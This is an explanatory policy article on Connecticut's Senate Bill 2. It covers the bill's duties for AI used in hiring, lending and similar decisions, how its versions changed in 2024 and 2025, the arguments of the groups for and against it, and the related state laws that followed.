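# Arguments for and against Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 on artificial intelligence, 2024–2025

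## What the bill required and who took which side

Senate Bill 2 (SB 2), *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence*, would have regulated the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and choosing tenants. Senator James Maroney, a Democrat from Milford who co-chaired the General Law Committee, championed the bill. The Connecticut Senate passed one version in 2024 and a narrower one in 2025. The House of Representatives voted on neither, and in 2026 the state enacted a different AI law.

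Supporters worried most about algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an AI system's treatment of people, or its effect on them, disfavors those in a legally protected class. "We have biases built into our society, and AI picks up on it," Senator Gary Winfield, a New Haven Democrat, told reporters, according to Connecticut Public (2024). Opponents argued about cost, timing, and whether older laws already dealt with the problem.

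Legislators produced at least seven versions of Senate Bill 2 between February 2024 and May 2025, so a complaint that was fair about one version could be wrong about the next. This section therefore starts with one version and one company.

### An employer buys a hiring tool

This section describes the version of Senate Bill 2 that the General Law Committee approved in March 2025, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under the bill, when a Connecticut manufacturer buys software that ranks job applicants by their résumés, the software company is the developer and the manufacturer is the deployer.

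The duties apply only if the software is a high-risk AI system, one that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making it. Consequential decisions include those about hiring, education, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. An AI output is a substantial factor if it alters the outcome, and the definition expressly includes any recommendation about a person that serves as a basis for the decision. A ranked list of applicants easily fits this definition. However, output does not count if a person took part in the data processing that produced it, meaningfully considered the data and had the authority to change the result. On a literal reading, a recruiter who skims the finished ranking probably does not meet that test, since the processing is already over, but a company's lawyer could argue otherwise.

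The manufacturer can do little without information from the developer. The developer must describe the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, and known limitations, summarize the types of data used to train it, and explain how it tested the tool for performance and discrimination. The developer may withhold trade secrets.

The manufacturer's basic duty is to use reasonable care to protect consumers, defined as Connecticut residents, from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Because "reasonable care" is vague, the bill included a rebuttable presumption. If the attorney general sues and the manufacturer has met its other duties under the deployer section, the court presumes that it used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise.

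Most of those other duties are paperwork. The manufacturer needs a risk management policy and program that sets out the principles, processes and staff it will use to find, document and mitigate discrimination risks. The policy has to be reasonable given the company's size and a recognized standard, such as the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A small firm would also need a program, though a smaller one.

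Next comes the impact assessment. For the ranking software this is a written analysis of:

- the tool's purpose and the benefits expected from it
- any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken against it
- the data going in and the outputs coming out
- the measures of performance, and the plans for monitoring the tool once it is in use

The manufacturer must write one when it starts using the tool, update it every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, and keep the records for three years after it stops using the tool. It must also check every year that the tool is not discriminating, and post a summary of its high-risk systems on its website.

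A company that bought software off the shelf could shift many of these duties to the developer. The developer had to agree by contract to take over the policy, the assessment, the annual review and the website statement. The company also had to use the tool as intended, the tool had to keep learning from a broad range of data and not just the company's own, and applicants had to be able to see the developer's assessment. The company kept its duty of care and all its direct obligations to applicants.

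Before the decision, the company must tell applicants that an AI system will play a part, what the system is for and how to reach the company. It must then tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, how far and in what way the system contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from. Rejected applicants may inspect their personal data and correct mistakes. They may appeal only if the decision rested on inaccurate personal data, so someone whose résumé the software processed correctly but ranked unfairly cannot appeal. Appeals must allow for human review if that is technically feasible.

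The manufacturer has 90 days to tell the attorney general if it discovers that the tool has discriminated against at least 1,000 consumers. An employer that screens fewer than 1,000 people in total will not have to report.

Only the attorney general could enforce these requirements. For the first year, starting in October 2026, the office had to give a company 60 days to correct any violation that could be corrected before it sued. After that, the office could choose whether to offer that time. A violation counted as an unfair trade practice, for which state law allows civil penalties of up to $5,000 if the violation is willful. Private individuals, including rejected applicants, could not sue under the bill. But they kept their existing rights, including claims under employment discrimination law, and the bill's presumption of reasonable care did not apply in other lawsuits.

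### What changed between the two committee bills

The same manufacturer would have faced different rules a year earlier. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), as the committee heard it in February 2024, treated the software as high-risk only if it made the decision or was a "controlling factor" in it, a phrase the definitions did not explain. The company would have had to notify applicants, but not give them an explanation or an appeal. It would also have had to assess the tool at the start and after modifications, but not every year.

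The 2025 committee bill was stricter than the 2024 bill in those respects but looser in others. The 2024 bill defined algorithmic discrimination as a condition that materially increases the risk of "unjustified" differential treatment or impact, while the 2025 bill required a use that results in "unlawful" treatment or impact. The 2025 bill also added a 1,000-person threshold for reporting and required companies to "mitigate" foreseeable risks rather than "eliminate" them. It treated insurers as compliant if they followed the Insurance Commissioner's rules on AI, made a similar allowance for banks under equivalent supervision, and delayed the main duties from July 2025 to October 2026.

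The 2025 bill reduced requirements most for developers of generative AI, which produces text and images. The 2024 bill would have required them to use reasonable care to protect against many harms, including emotional injury, intrusions on privacy and infringement of intellectual property. The 2025 bill mainly required developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to the companies building on those models, and to label synthetic content. But it also added a third regulated party, the "integrator", which builds someone else's high-risk system into its own product.

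At the 2025 hearing, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, called the bill "significantly more expansive" than the one the Senate had passed in 2024, while the Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information complained that it weakened consumer protection. Each had a point, since the Forum was referring to the range of technologies covered and the Council to the reporting threshold, the definition of discrimination and the limits on public disclosure.

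SB 2 had more than one version each year. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA), a statewide employers' group that lobbied on the bill, tracked the 2024 amendments closely. According to its *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024), the text already included the "substantial factor" test and explanations and appeals for rejected applicants when the Senate voted that April. It also exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees that did not train the system on their own data. CBIA thought the exemption nearly useless because hiring software would presumably need tuning on the employer's data. The 2025 committee bill had no exemption based on company size.

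### The sections that nearly everyone liked

SB 2 was also an economic development bill. The 2024 version proposed an online "Connecticut Citizens AI Academy" at Charter Oak State College, certificate programs in AI skills, a plan for offering high-performance computing to businesses and researchers, and a secure "confidential computing cluster". The 2025 version kept the academy and the cluster and added a regulatory sandbox, in which companies could test AI systems for up to 18 months while exempt from some of the rules.

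CBIA supported the training and computing sections in 2024, and in 2025 the Chamber of Progress backed the bill's workforce programs although it opposed the bill. The reservations about these sections came mostly from the agencies that would have had to run the programs. The state's chief data officer found the academy and sandbox provisions "overly prescriptive", and the Labor Department pointed out that it does not train people directly. These complaints were about administration. The fight was over the regulatory sections, which were sections 1 to 7 in the first 2024 text and 1 to 10 in the 2025 committee bill.

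### Two Senate votes and no House vote

The General Law Committee held its first hearing on February 29, 2024, and approved a revised bill 22–0 on March 12. The revision gave enforcement power to two more agencies, the Department of Consumer Protection and the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, and let individuals file complaints with the commission, which is the state's civil rights agency. CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024) called this a "back-door private right of action". On April 17 the Senate restored the attorney general as sole enforcer and added the right of appeal.

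The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 29–6 on April 22, and the Senate passed it 24–12 on April 24, with every Republican opposed. The bill reached the House calendar on April 25, the last action listed in LegiScan's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Maroney tried again in 2025. The hearing was on February 26, and the General Law Committee approved a substitute 17–4 on March 21. The Senate passed the bill 32–4 on May 14, but only after an amendment cut most of its regulatory provisions. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025), the amendment removed the duty of reasonable care, the separate obligations of developers, integrators and deployers, and the rules on algorithmic discrimination.

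The manufacturer would no longer have needed a risk policy or an impact assessment. It would still have had to notify applicants and, after rejecting one, explain the decision, let the applicant correct their data, and allow an appeal if the data were wrong. The list of consequential decisions no longer included insurance and health care. The bill required far less of companies, and eight more senators voted for it than in 2024.

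The House did not vote that year either. Governor Ned Lamont, who was wary of Connecticut regulating ahead of its neighbors, had threatened a veto. No version of the bill reached his desk, so a trade report that says he vetoed SB 2 is wrong.

### Who wanted what

The positions do not divide into two camps. The sources for 2024 are largely interested parties and the press. CBIA's *Public, Industry Debate Sweeping AI Bill* (2024) describes a hearing at which CBIA testified, though it quotes the other industry witnesses at length. Several of them cited the AI Working Group, which the legislature had set up in 2023 and which had reached no consensus on regulating private companies. Christopher Gilrein of TechNet, a technology trade group, said the regulatory sections were "far more extensive" than the group had recommended and asked legislators to hold them until the next session. The Computer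 & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) wrote to the committee to raise concerns.

The record for 2025 is better because the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025) summarizes the testimony witness by witness. However, the entry for Workday, a maker of human resources software, mistakenly switches to the name Accenture partway through, which makes it look as if Accenture, a consulting firm, asked for four amendments. Workday made those requests. Accenture, whose entry comes just before Workday's, took no position on the bill.

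| Group | Kind of group | Year | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Technology Association | Technology trade group | 2024 | Opposed |
| TechNet | Technology trade group | 2024 | Asked for delay of the regulatory sections |
| State Privacy and Security Coalition | Industry coalition | 2024 | Asked for closer alignment with the Working Group |
| CCIA | Technology trade group | 2024 | Raised concerns |
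| CBIA | Employers' association | 2024 | Concerned about the regulatory sections; supported training and computing |
| Microsoft, IBM | Technology companies | 2024 | In favor |
| Google | Technology company | 2024 | Neutral |
| CBIA | Employers' association | 2025 | Asked for a small-business exemption |
| Chamber of Progress | Technology industry group | 2025 | Opposed; supported workforce programs |
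| State Privacy and Security Coalition | Industry coalition | 2025 | Opposed; proposed detailed amendments |
| R Street Institute, Yankee Institute | Free-market think tanks | 2025 | Opposed |
| Connecticut Hospital Association | Hospitals | 2025 | Opposed; asked for a health care exemption |
| Business Software Alliance | Software trade group | 2025 | Asked for amendments |
| Workday | Software company | 2025 | Supported the framework; asked for amendments |
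| VRSim, soEasie.com | Small technology firms | 2025 | In support; soEasie.com asked for a small-business exemption |
| Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) | Privacy advocates | 2025 | In support; suggested strengthening |
| ACLU of Connecticut | Civil liberties group | 2025 | In support only if amended |
| Consumer Reports | Consumer group | 2025 | In support only if amended |
| Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) | Digital rights group | 2025 | In support only if amended |
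| NAACP of Connecticut | Civil rights group | 2025 | Opposed unless amended |
| Connecticut AFL-CIO | Union federation | 2025 | Asked for changes, including bargaining over AI in public work |
| AFSCME Council 4 | Public and private sector union | 2025 | Asked for changes; endorsed the AFL-CIO's language |
| AFT | Teachers' union | 2025 | Asked for a "handful of small changes" and a private right of action |

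The technology industry was split in both years, and company size does not explain the split. Microsoft and IBM favored the 2024 bill, while the Consumer Technology Association, most of whose members are small or mid-sized, opposed it. In 2025 two small firms testified in support. An operations manager at VRSim argued that without clear rules a few very large companies would dominate the field.

What a company sells, and to whom, is a better guide to its position. Workday sells software to employers, so it would have been the developer in the hiring example, and it called the bill's accountability tools "practical and familiar". It disliked the exemptions for deployers, arguing that if the buyer of a hiring tool is exempt, the seller bears all the responsibility. CBIA, speaking for the buyers, wanted small employers exempt, so the two business requests conflicted.

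Groups were similarly divided over the definitions. Workday wanted a narrower meaning of "substantial factor", arguing that the existing one would cover low-risk tools, and the State Privacy and Security Coalition wanted only decisions without human review to count as high-risk. AARP, which supported the transparency provisions, asked for a broader definition. Consumer Reports wanted to remove industry-wide exemptions and the companies' chance to cure violations, and to let people sue.

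The ACLU's "supports if amended" and the NAACP's "opposes unless amended" differed more in stance than in substance. Both objected to exemptions that they thought would let companies escape the law, and the NAACP said the bill "could be a strong bill". The ACLU objected more sharply that a company had only to complete an impact assessment, not fix the problems it found. That was true of the assessment requirement alone, but the 2025 committee bill also required a program to mitigate risks and an annual check for discrimination. Still, a company that had done all of this only on paper would have had the presumption in its favor in court.

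## Compliance costs and the effect on innovation

Business opponents argued that SB 2 would cost more than it was worth. Their case ran roughly as follows:

1. The duties would fall on ordinary businesses that use AI, not just on technology companies.
2. Much of the cost would be fixed, so small firms would pay more in proportion to their size.
3. Companies would respond by giving up useful tools or leaving Connecticut.
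4. The loss would exceed any benefit to consumers.

Opponents had good grounds for saying that the 2025 committee bill applied to ordinary employers and would burden small ones more than large ones. They had much less evidence about how companies would respond.

### How much of an ordinary hiring process the bill covered

A week after the February hearing, CBIA claimed in *Lawmakers Review Sweeping AI Bill* (2025) that nearly every stage of a small employer's hiring process would require an impact assessment. But under the bill, a tool needed an assessment only if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The table applies that test to each tool CBIA listed, using the Connecticut General Assembly's text of the bill as the committee heard it.

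| Tool | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant screening software | Yes | It evaluates a person, and the employer uses the result in hiring |
| Filter that shows only qualified applicants | Yes | No recruiter sees the applicants it hides |
| Writing-sample analysis | Yes, if the score counts toward hiring | Same as screening |
| Résumé parsing | Only if it rates the applicant | Copying names and dates into a form is a "narrow procedural task", which the bill excluded |
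| Salary tools | Depends on the use | Pay is a consequential decision, but a market range for a job opening concerns no particular person |
| Job boards and social media advertising | Probably not, for an ordinary posting | The employer is not using the platform to decide about anyone |
| Interview scheduling and status notices | No | They do not change who gets the job |

CBIA was right about tools that judge applicants, but the bill was meant to cover those. It was wrong about scheduling tools, except those that also choose whom to interview. Job advertising is the hardest case. A platform that shows a warehouse job mainly to young men affects who gets hired, and an employer that pays for such targeting is closer to being covered by the bill than one that simply posts a vacancy.

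The February text did not define "narrow procedural task", so a cautious employer might have assessed its résumé parser anyway. The Connecticut General Assembly's April substitute gave examples, including sorting documents and detecting duplicate applications. The Senate's May amendment also listed software that manages meeting schedules.

These lists gave companies less protection than they seemed to. The February bill excluded spreadsheets, anti-fraud tools and similar technology unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision, but a tool that was not a substantial factor was not high-risk anyway. The State Privacy and Security Coalition correctly called this language "circular". In April the committee moved the exclusion for narrow tasks into the same list, so it then worked mostly as guidance.

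CBIA also overcounted the assessments employers would need. It wrote that screening software, filters and résumé parsers would each need their own, but the bill let one assessment cover "a comparable set" of systems. An employer could plausibly have written one for all the tools that rate applicants and another for a tool that recommends pay. It could also have reused an assessment written for another law if the two were similar in scope, or contracted with the developer to do the work.

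Two assessments a year is a burden for a company with no lawyer or data analyst. This objection became stronger in 2025 because that year's bill, unlike the version the Senate passed in 2024, had no exemption based on company size.

### Hospitals and insurers

The Connecticut Hospital Association's *SB 2, An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the bill "reaches practically every use of AI in healthcare" and asked for an exemption for all such uses. The association listed tools that flag abnormalities in medical images, predict drug theft, fill empty appointments, and detect dangerous drug interactions, as well as virtual patients for training students. It said the bill would make these uses unaffordable or subject them to excessive red tape.

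The list does not support "practically every use". Virtual patients are not used to decide anyone's care. Appointment software usually isn't either, although a program that double-books patients predicted to miss their visits might affect their access to a doctor. A tool that flags a possible tumor could well be a substantial factor in a patient's treatment, but the bill exempted devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. AdvaMed, the medical device makers' association, acknowledged this exemption.

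The hospitals had a stronger case when they called the health care exemptions confusing. LeadingAge Connecticut, which represents providers of services for older people, thanked the committee for "explicitly exempting" organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The hospitals are also covered by HIPAA, yet they thought the bill applied to nearly everything they did. The April substitute did not clear up the confusion. It exempted AI-generated health care recommendations only if a provider had to act on them and they were "not considered to be high risk", but the bill's main duties already applied only to high-risk systems.

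Dr. Rocco Orlando of the health system Hartford HealthCare proposed exempting organizations on the condition that they keep an inventory of their AI systems and monitor them, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's summary of the testimony. He conceded that some medical algorithms will "inevitably" show bias, which makes a blanket exemption harder to defend.

The Senate's May amendment gave hospitals more than they had asked for. It removed health care from the bill's consequential decisions and also exempted every organization covered by HIPAA from the notice, explanation and appeal rules, whatever the organization used AI for. Read literally, the amendment would have let a hospital rank job applicants with software without telling them. The hospital association describes its members as the state's largest collective employer, so this was a big gap in the protection for job seekers.

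Insurers argued mainly that the bill would duplicate existing rules. Three trade associations submitted identical testimony pointing out that Connecticut's insurance regulator had already issued a bulletin on insurers' use of AI, following a national model. The Connecticut Association of Health Plans asked the committee to extend the HIPAA exemption to health insurers. The duplication argument was narrower than the hospitals' because it depended only on the claim that a second set of rules would add cost without adding much protection. The committee largely accepted it in its allowance for insurers.

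### What compliance would cost a small firm

An impact assessment takes much the same work whether a company hires five people a year or five thousand, which is the basis of the small-business objection. The bill only partly addressed this. The risk management program had to be reasonable for a company's size, and the assessment had to include only what the company knew or could reasonably find out, but the list of items to cover in the assessment was the same for every company.

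The bill also required the attorney general to set up an education and assistance program for small businesses, but only "within available appropriations", so the legislature could have passed the bill without paying for the program. CBIA fairly objected to this. Krechevsky (2025) reported in *Business, industry groups raise concerns about CT’s efforts to regulate artificial intelligence* that CBIA's lobbyist, Chris Davis, asked the committee to exempt small businesses from all ten regulatory sections. Jessica Olander (2025), president of a chamber of commerce with more than 550 members in the Hartford area, asked for the same exemption.

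The Consumer Technology Association (2025) accepted enforcement by the attorney general and welcomed the rebuttable presumption, but it called annual assessments an excessive burden, particularly for startups. It wanted companies to reassess a system only after substantially modifying it. This would have saved money, but a hiring tool that kept learning from new data might never have needed a second assessment, because the bill did not count changes from a system's own continued learning as modifications if the company had planned for them in its first assessment. The company would still have had to check the tool for discrimination every year.

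The only statewide cost figure came from the Chamber of Progress, which estimated about $224 million. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's summary, the group's witness, Brianna January, explained how it reached that estimate. But the summary gives only the total, without the number of companies, the cost per company, or whether the cost is annual or one-time, so readers cannot use it to check the figure.

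The number of companies probably affects the total most. Suppose, purely for illustration, that compliance cost $7,500 per company. A total of $224 million would then imply about 30,000 companies, or one in ten of the roughly 300,000 small businesses that supporters of the bill said Connecticut had. If only one in a hundred used a high-risk system, the total would be about $22 million. CBIA's list therefore matters, because an estimate that treats every scheduling tool and job posting as high-risk will be far too high.

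CBIA's articles, the R Street Institute's testimony and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter do not include any company's actual spending on compliance with a comparable law. The closest evidence to firsthand experience came from Connecticut founders, who supported the bill.

Matthew Wallace runs VRSim, an East Hartford company that makes virtual reality training for trades such as welding. He told the committee that VRSim already factored the cost of AI testing into product development. He liked that SB 2 required testing only for bias, which kept the extra cost down, and he concluded that AI adoption could be "both responsible and cost-effective". In his op-ed *Responsible AI legislation that will help small businesses*, Wallace described the bill as guiding companies' work rather than controlling it.

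This testimony is useful because it comes from someone who builds products, but the bill may not have required much of VRSim. A welding simulator does not decide who gets a job or a loan. The February bill did cover assessments and certification in vocational training, so a simulator that graded trainees might have counted as high-risk, but the April substitute dropped both examples and referred to "access" to training instead. A company that sells hiring software would have had far more requirements to meet. VRSim also stood to gain from the bill's economic development provisions. In its account of the hearing, VRSim (2025) called for an AI institute that would fund research and help startups grow.

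Rock Vitale, the founder of soEasie.com and one of the bill's best-known supporters in the startup world, made a more general case for regulation. He told the Hartford Business Journal (2025) that "when people know what the rules of the road are," they can see the requirements more clearly. He favored testing AI that decides who gets a loan or an apartment. Vitale had taken part in strategy sessions with Senator Maroney's team, but he still asked the committee to consider exempting small businesses because they have fewer resources for compliance. He agreed with CBIA that the same duties would be harder on small companies.

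Eighteen small business owners, three of them based outside Connecticut, later asked House Speaker Matthew Ritter for a vote on the bill, according to the Hartford Business Journal's *Group of small business owners sends letter to CT House Speaker*. They wrote that they could not afford lawyers to work through a patchwork of rules and wanted one clear framework. They were endorsing the amended bill, which no longer required impact assessments or risk programs. Their letter is therefore evidence that some small firms could accept requirements for notices and explanations, but it is little evidence of whether they could have afforded to comply with the committee bill.

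### Whether companies would give up AI or leave

Davis told the committee that many small businesses lacked the time and money to comply and "may choose not to use beneficial artificial intelligence". This is plausible for a firm that saves a few hours a month with a résumé filter, since it will go back to reading résumés if an assessment takes more time than the filter saves.

The survey evidence for a wider retreat is thin. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber Letter to Speaker Ritter on SB 2* (2024) reported that nearly a quarter of small businesses in the United States already used AI to increase their profits and that 39% were expected to use it within a year. Both figures came from the Chamber's own report of September 2023, months before the first text of SB 2, so they do not measure the bill's effect on AI use. They also do not separate uses such as writing advertisements from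 uses such as choosing tenants. The letter said that a "significant number" of small companies were avoiding AI because of legal worries, but it did not give the number, which would be the most useful figure. Even with that number, the bill's likely effect on these companies would be unclear. They might welcome clearer rules, as Vitale argued, or they might see the bill as one more thing to get wrong.

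Adam Thierer (2025), in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2*, argued that only the largest companies, with "massive compliance teams", could cope. He quoted an analyst at a venture capital firm who pointed out that some startups have no full-time lawyer and would have to take engineers away from their products. He also cited a letter from small AI developers making the same complaint about a similar bill in Colorado. Fixed costs do favor big companies, but saying that only the largest could cope goes too far. Many small firms would have been deployers of software they bought, and could have arranged for the developer to do most of the paperwork. A developer can spread the cost of one assessment over hundreds of customers. However, the developer would have to agree to do this, and a small customer has little bargaining power.

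More broadly, Thierer warned that SB 2 copied the European Union's approach, and noted that the United States had 19 of the world's 25 largest digital companies by market value while Europe had two. The gap is real, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a law like SB 2, because companies take decades to grow to that size and Thierer himself called the EU's AI Act "new". Europe also differs from the United States in its capital markets, its languages and much else. Parts of the software industry were less alarmed by European rules. The Business Software Alliance asked Connecticut to bring its requirements for general-purpose AI closer to the EU's to make them more workable.

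The bill's text weakens the argument that companies would leave Connecticut. SB 2 applied to anyone "doing business in this state" who deployed a high-risk AI system there, wherever the company had its headquarters. A lender that moved from Stamford to New York would still have had to comply unless it stopped using AI to decide on loans to Connecticut residents. A more realistic worry is that some companies would not offer certain products in Connecticut, or that investors would see the state as unfriendly and put their money elsewhere.

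The $224 million estimate counts the bill's costs but not its benefits, so even an accurate figure would not have shown that the bill did more harm than good. Some of the losses opponents counted might also have been effects the bill was meant to have. If a landlord drops a tenant-screening tool because they cannot show that it is fair, the landlord loses some convenience, but whether anyone else is worse off depends on how the tool was treating applicants. The Yankee Institute preferred rewards for voluntary compliance, which would cost businesses less, but companies with a lot to hide would have little reason to sign up.

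### Human review in the amended bill

The Senate's May amendment removed most of what CBIA had complained about, but CBIA still objected to human review. In *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025), it warned that businesses would have to meet with "any consumer that disagrees with a decision". After the bill died, it repeated its concern about the cost of human review in *AI Regulatory Measure Fails* (2025).

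The amendment did not require a meeting. As in the committee bill, a person could appeal only over incorrect personal data, with human review only "if technically feasible".

The amendment also made errors harder to find. The committee bill had let people examine the personal data that the system used. The New England Connectivity and Telecommunications Association wanted that right removed because it conflicted with the state's privacy law. The amendment dropped it but kept the right to correct the data. Some people could still have seen their data under the privacy law, but most rejected applicants would probably not have taken that extra step.

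CBIA could have made a stronger argument about the work the bill would require. Even invalid appeals take time, because someone has to read each complaint to find out whether it really concerns incorrect data. The company would also have to explain every adverse decision, even if no one appealed. An employer that rejected 400 applicants with the help of AI would have to provide 400 explanations. Software could write most of these, but someone would have to set it up and check that the reasons were true. For most employers, this would probably have cost more than the appeals.

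CBIA's other remaining concern was that "any substantive regulation of AI use" might discourage investment in Connecticut. Only an amendment that removed the regulation altogether could have met that objection. However, CBIA's *Lawmakers Advance AI Regulatory Bills* (2025) supported the disclosure requirements in Governor Lamont's competing bill, along with a statement that existing discrimination law already applies to AI, because neither would burden employers too much.

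## Whether Connecticut should act early and without other states

Opponents of SB 2 also argued that AI was too new to regulate, that the federal government should act first, and that a small state should not act alone. They often made these claims together, but each implies a different remedy. If AI is too new to regulate, a federal law would also be a mistake. If the federal government should act first, a state has to decide how long to wait. If the only problem is that Connecticut would be acting alone, the objection no longer applies once enough other states pass similar laws.

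### Requests for more time in 2024

Christopher Gilrein of TechNet asked legislators to hold the regulatory sections until the next session. CBIA quotes him as saying that federal agencies were already working on transparency, explainability and bias under a White House executive order, and that Connecticut might adopt standards that did not match national ones. That was a sensible reason to wait a year, but it did not hold up because President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than two weeks into the session Gilrein had suggested waiting for.

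On April 30, 2024, six days after the Senate vote, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged Speaker Matthew Ritter not to take up the bill that term, arguing that AI was complex and the bill's scope was "vast". With about a week left in the session, representatives had good reason to feel rushed. But the Chamber didn't name anything to wait for, and AI was not going to get simpler, so a legislator who accepted this argument in 2024 could have accepted it again every year.

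The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), which wanted stronger rules, also told the committee to take its time. It said waiting even until the next session would be "far better" than confusing or undermining existing civil rights, consumer and labor protections. It objected especially to the "controlling factor" test, because a company could escape the bill by having an employee rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. The company would then not have to disclose the software, so nobody could challenge its claim to be exempt. CDT pointed to New York City's law on hiring software, which has a similar limit. Researchers had found that few companies were carrying out the audits or making the disclosures it required.

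A short delay helped by CDT's standard, because the spring 2024 amendments brought both the test and the explanations for rejected applicants close to what it had requested. The longer delay was worse for CDT, since the Senate removed the discrimination rules altogether in 2025.

### The Lamont administration's case in 2025

Daniel O'Keefe, the governor's top economic adviser, testified against the regulatory sections in February 2025. "We're too early here," he told the committee, according to CT Mirror. He said that Connecticut has 1% of the U.S. population and that he saw no reason for it to be the first state in its region, and the second in the country after Colorado, to set the terms of AI regulation. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's summary, he wanted a regional approach if the federal government did not act.

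O'Keefe supported the bill's economic development sections. But he wrote that the regulatory sections would have "many unintended adverse consequences for the Connecticut economy", according to a news story reposted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025). As evidence, he cited the economic damage that followed past attempts to ban technologies. These were poor comparisons because SB 2 was not a ban. An employer that met the bill's duties could have kept using its hiring software.

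Connecticut's own data privacy law is a closer comparison. Maroney noted that the state was the fifth to pass one, in 2022. The law shows that a small state can regulate technology companies before most others do. But it only partly supports his case, because SB 2 would have made Connecticut the second state to pass such a law, which is riskier than being the fifth.

Representative Roland Lemar, who co-chaired the committee with Maroney, replied to O'Keefe that some academic research suggests governments do best to build regulatory structures at the start of an industrial revolution, before industries become entrenched. O'Keefe did not respond. Waiting has a drawback, because the maker of a hiring tool will resist redesigning it once thousands of employers depend on it. But legislators who act early know less about which harms will matter. The law Connecticut passed in 2026 has long sections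 on companion chatbots, which the main duties in SB 2 did not address.

After the 2024 election, few people in Hartford expected much federal action on AI. Senate President Martin Looney said the election had made it "impossible for the next four years", and O'Keefe did not disagree. Outside groups still supported the idea. Thierer, in his testimony for the R Street Institute, cited Colorado Governor Jared Polis's call for a "cohesive federal approach" that would override varying state rules.

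O'Keefe's population figure supports the concern that some companies would withdraw products from Connecticut, since a national vendor might redesign its software for California but not for so small a market. That risk would shrink as more states adopted similar rules.

### How much company Connecticut had

Speaker Ritter thought too few other states had acted. "Colorado's not enough," he said on the day of the hearing. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, was already seeking changes to the law he had signed the year before. Maroney replied that Virginia's legislature had passed a bill and that Rhode Island, New York and Massachusetts were considering others. CT Mirror (2025) later reported that legislators in 45 states had filed at least 550 AI bills that year, but only eight states were attempting comprehensive regulation. Because most bills fail, eight is a better guide than 550 to how many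 laws companies would face, but it is still too high.

In May, hours before the Senate vote, Governor Lamont worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations" in which Connecticut would be "probably stricter and broader than most". These are separate complaints, because states whose rules differ create a patchwork even if all the rules are mild. Legislators could make the bill less strict by cutting it, which they did that night.

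The patchwork argument also applies to some businesses more than others. A national lender would have to track every state's rules, while a restaurant that hires only in Connecticut would have to follow just one state's. The restaurant's software supplier might still pass on the cost of complying with other states' rules.

The Business Software Alliance, by contrast, told the committee that AI rules work best when they work across markets, and noted that Connecticut lawmakers were sharing information with other states. This implies that states should respond to a patchwork of laws by passing similar ones. Maroney belonged to a network of state legislators trying to do that, but Privacy Daily's *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025) reported that he said in April their working group was "on pause". The Future of Privacy Forum had stopped helping to run it.

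The Future of Privacy Forum had also become less supportive of the bill. In the Forum's *Setting the Stage*, Tatiana Rice, its deputy director for U.S. legislation, called the 2024 version "groundbreaking" and saw it emerging as a framework for other states. A year later she testified that the new draft covered more kinds of technology than any existing state law and would be "one of the most extensive AI regulations in the US". She suggested borrowing parts of the Colorado and Virginia bills. This criticism was more damaging than O'Keefe's because it came from a group that had liked the earlier version. It also weakened Maroney's best reply, because similar bills in other states would not have spared companies much extra work if Connecticut's rules went well beyond everyone else's.

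Some supporters wanted Connecticut to act early. The privacy group EPIC, in its *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025), credited the state with helping to start a national conversation about AI risks and urged it to "lead the nation". But Connecticut could lead only if other states followed, and the only state that had enacted a similar law was reconsidering it.

Thierer called Colorado a "cautionary tale". Governor Polis had signed the state's AI law while warning of a "complex compliance regime", and a task force set up to address the complaints had reported firm disagreements without resolving them. This was good evidence that the law was politically unstable, which mattered to a state thinking of copying it. It did not show what compliance would cost, because the law had not taken effect.

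### What happened in Virginia, Colorado and Washington

Virginia dropped out first. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed its bill on March 24, 2025, three days after Connecticut's General Law Committee approved SB 2.

In August 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, and in May 2026, before it took effect, replaced it with SB 26-189. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, report that the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the requirement for risk assessments but keeps notice before use, the right to correct personal data after an adverse decision, and the right to have a person reconsider that decision.

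Colorado's decision to abandon its version of impact assessments is the best evidence for the opponents' advice that Connecticut not act alone. Under the 2025 committee bill, Connecticut's main duties would have begun in October 2026, a few months after Colorado's decision. Unless legislators had amended the bill in the meantime, Connecticut employers would then have had to write impact assessments.

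Thierer was therefore right that Colorado was a poor model. But Colorado's legislature replaced its law with a narrower one, and the parts it kept resemble the version of SB 2 that Connecticut's Senate passed in May 2025. Colorado's original duties never took effect, so its experience did not settle whether they would have cost too much or prevented discrimination.

As Looney predicted, Congress had passed no national rules on AI in hiring or lending when Connecticut enacted its law in May 2026. In May 2025, state Senate Majority Leader Bob Duff pointed out that congressional Republicans were proposing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The U.S. House passed the moratorium as part of a budget bill, but the U.S. Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1 on July 1.

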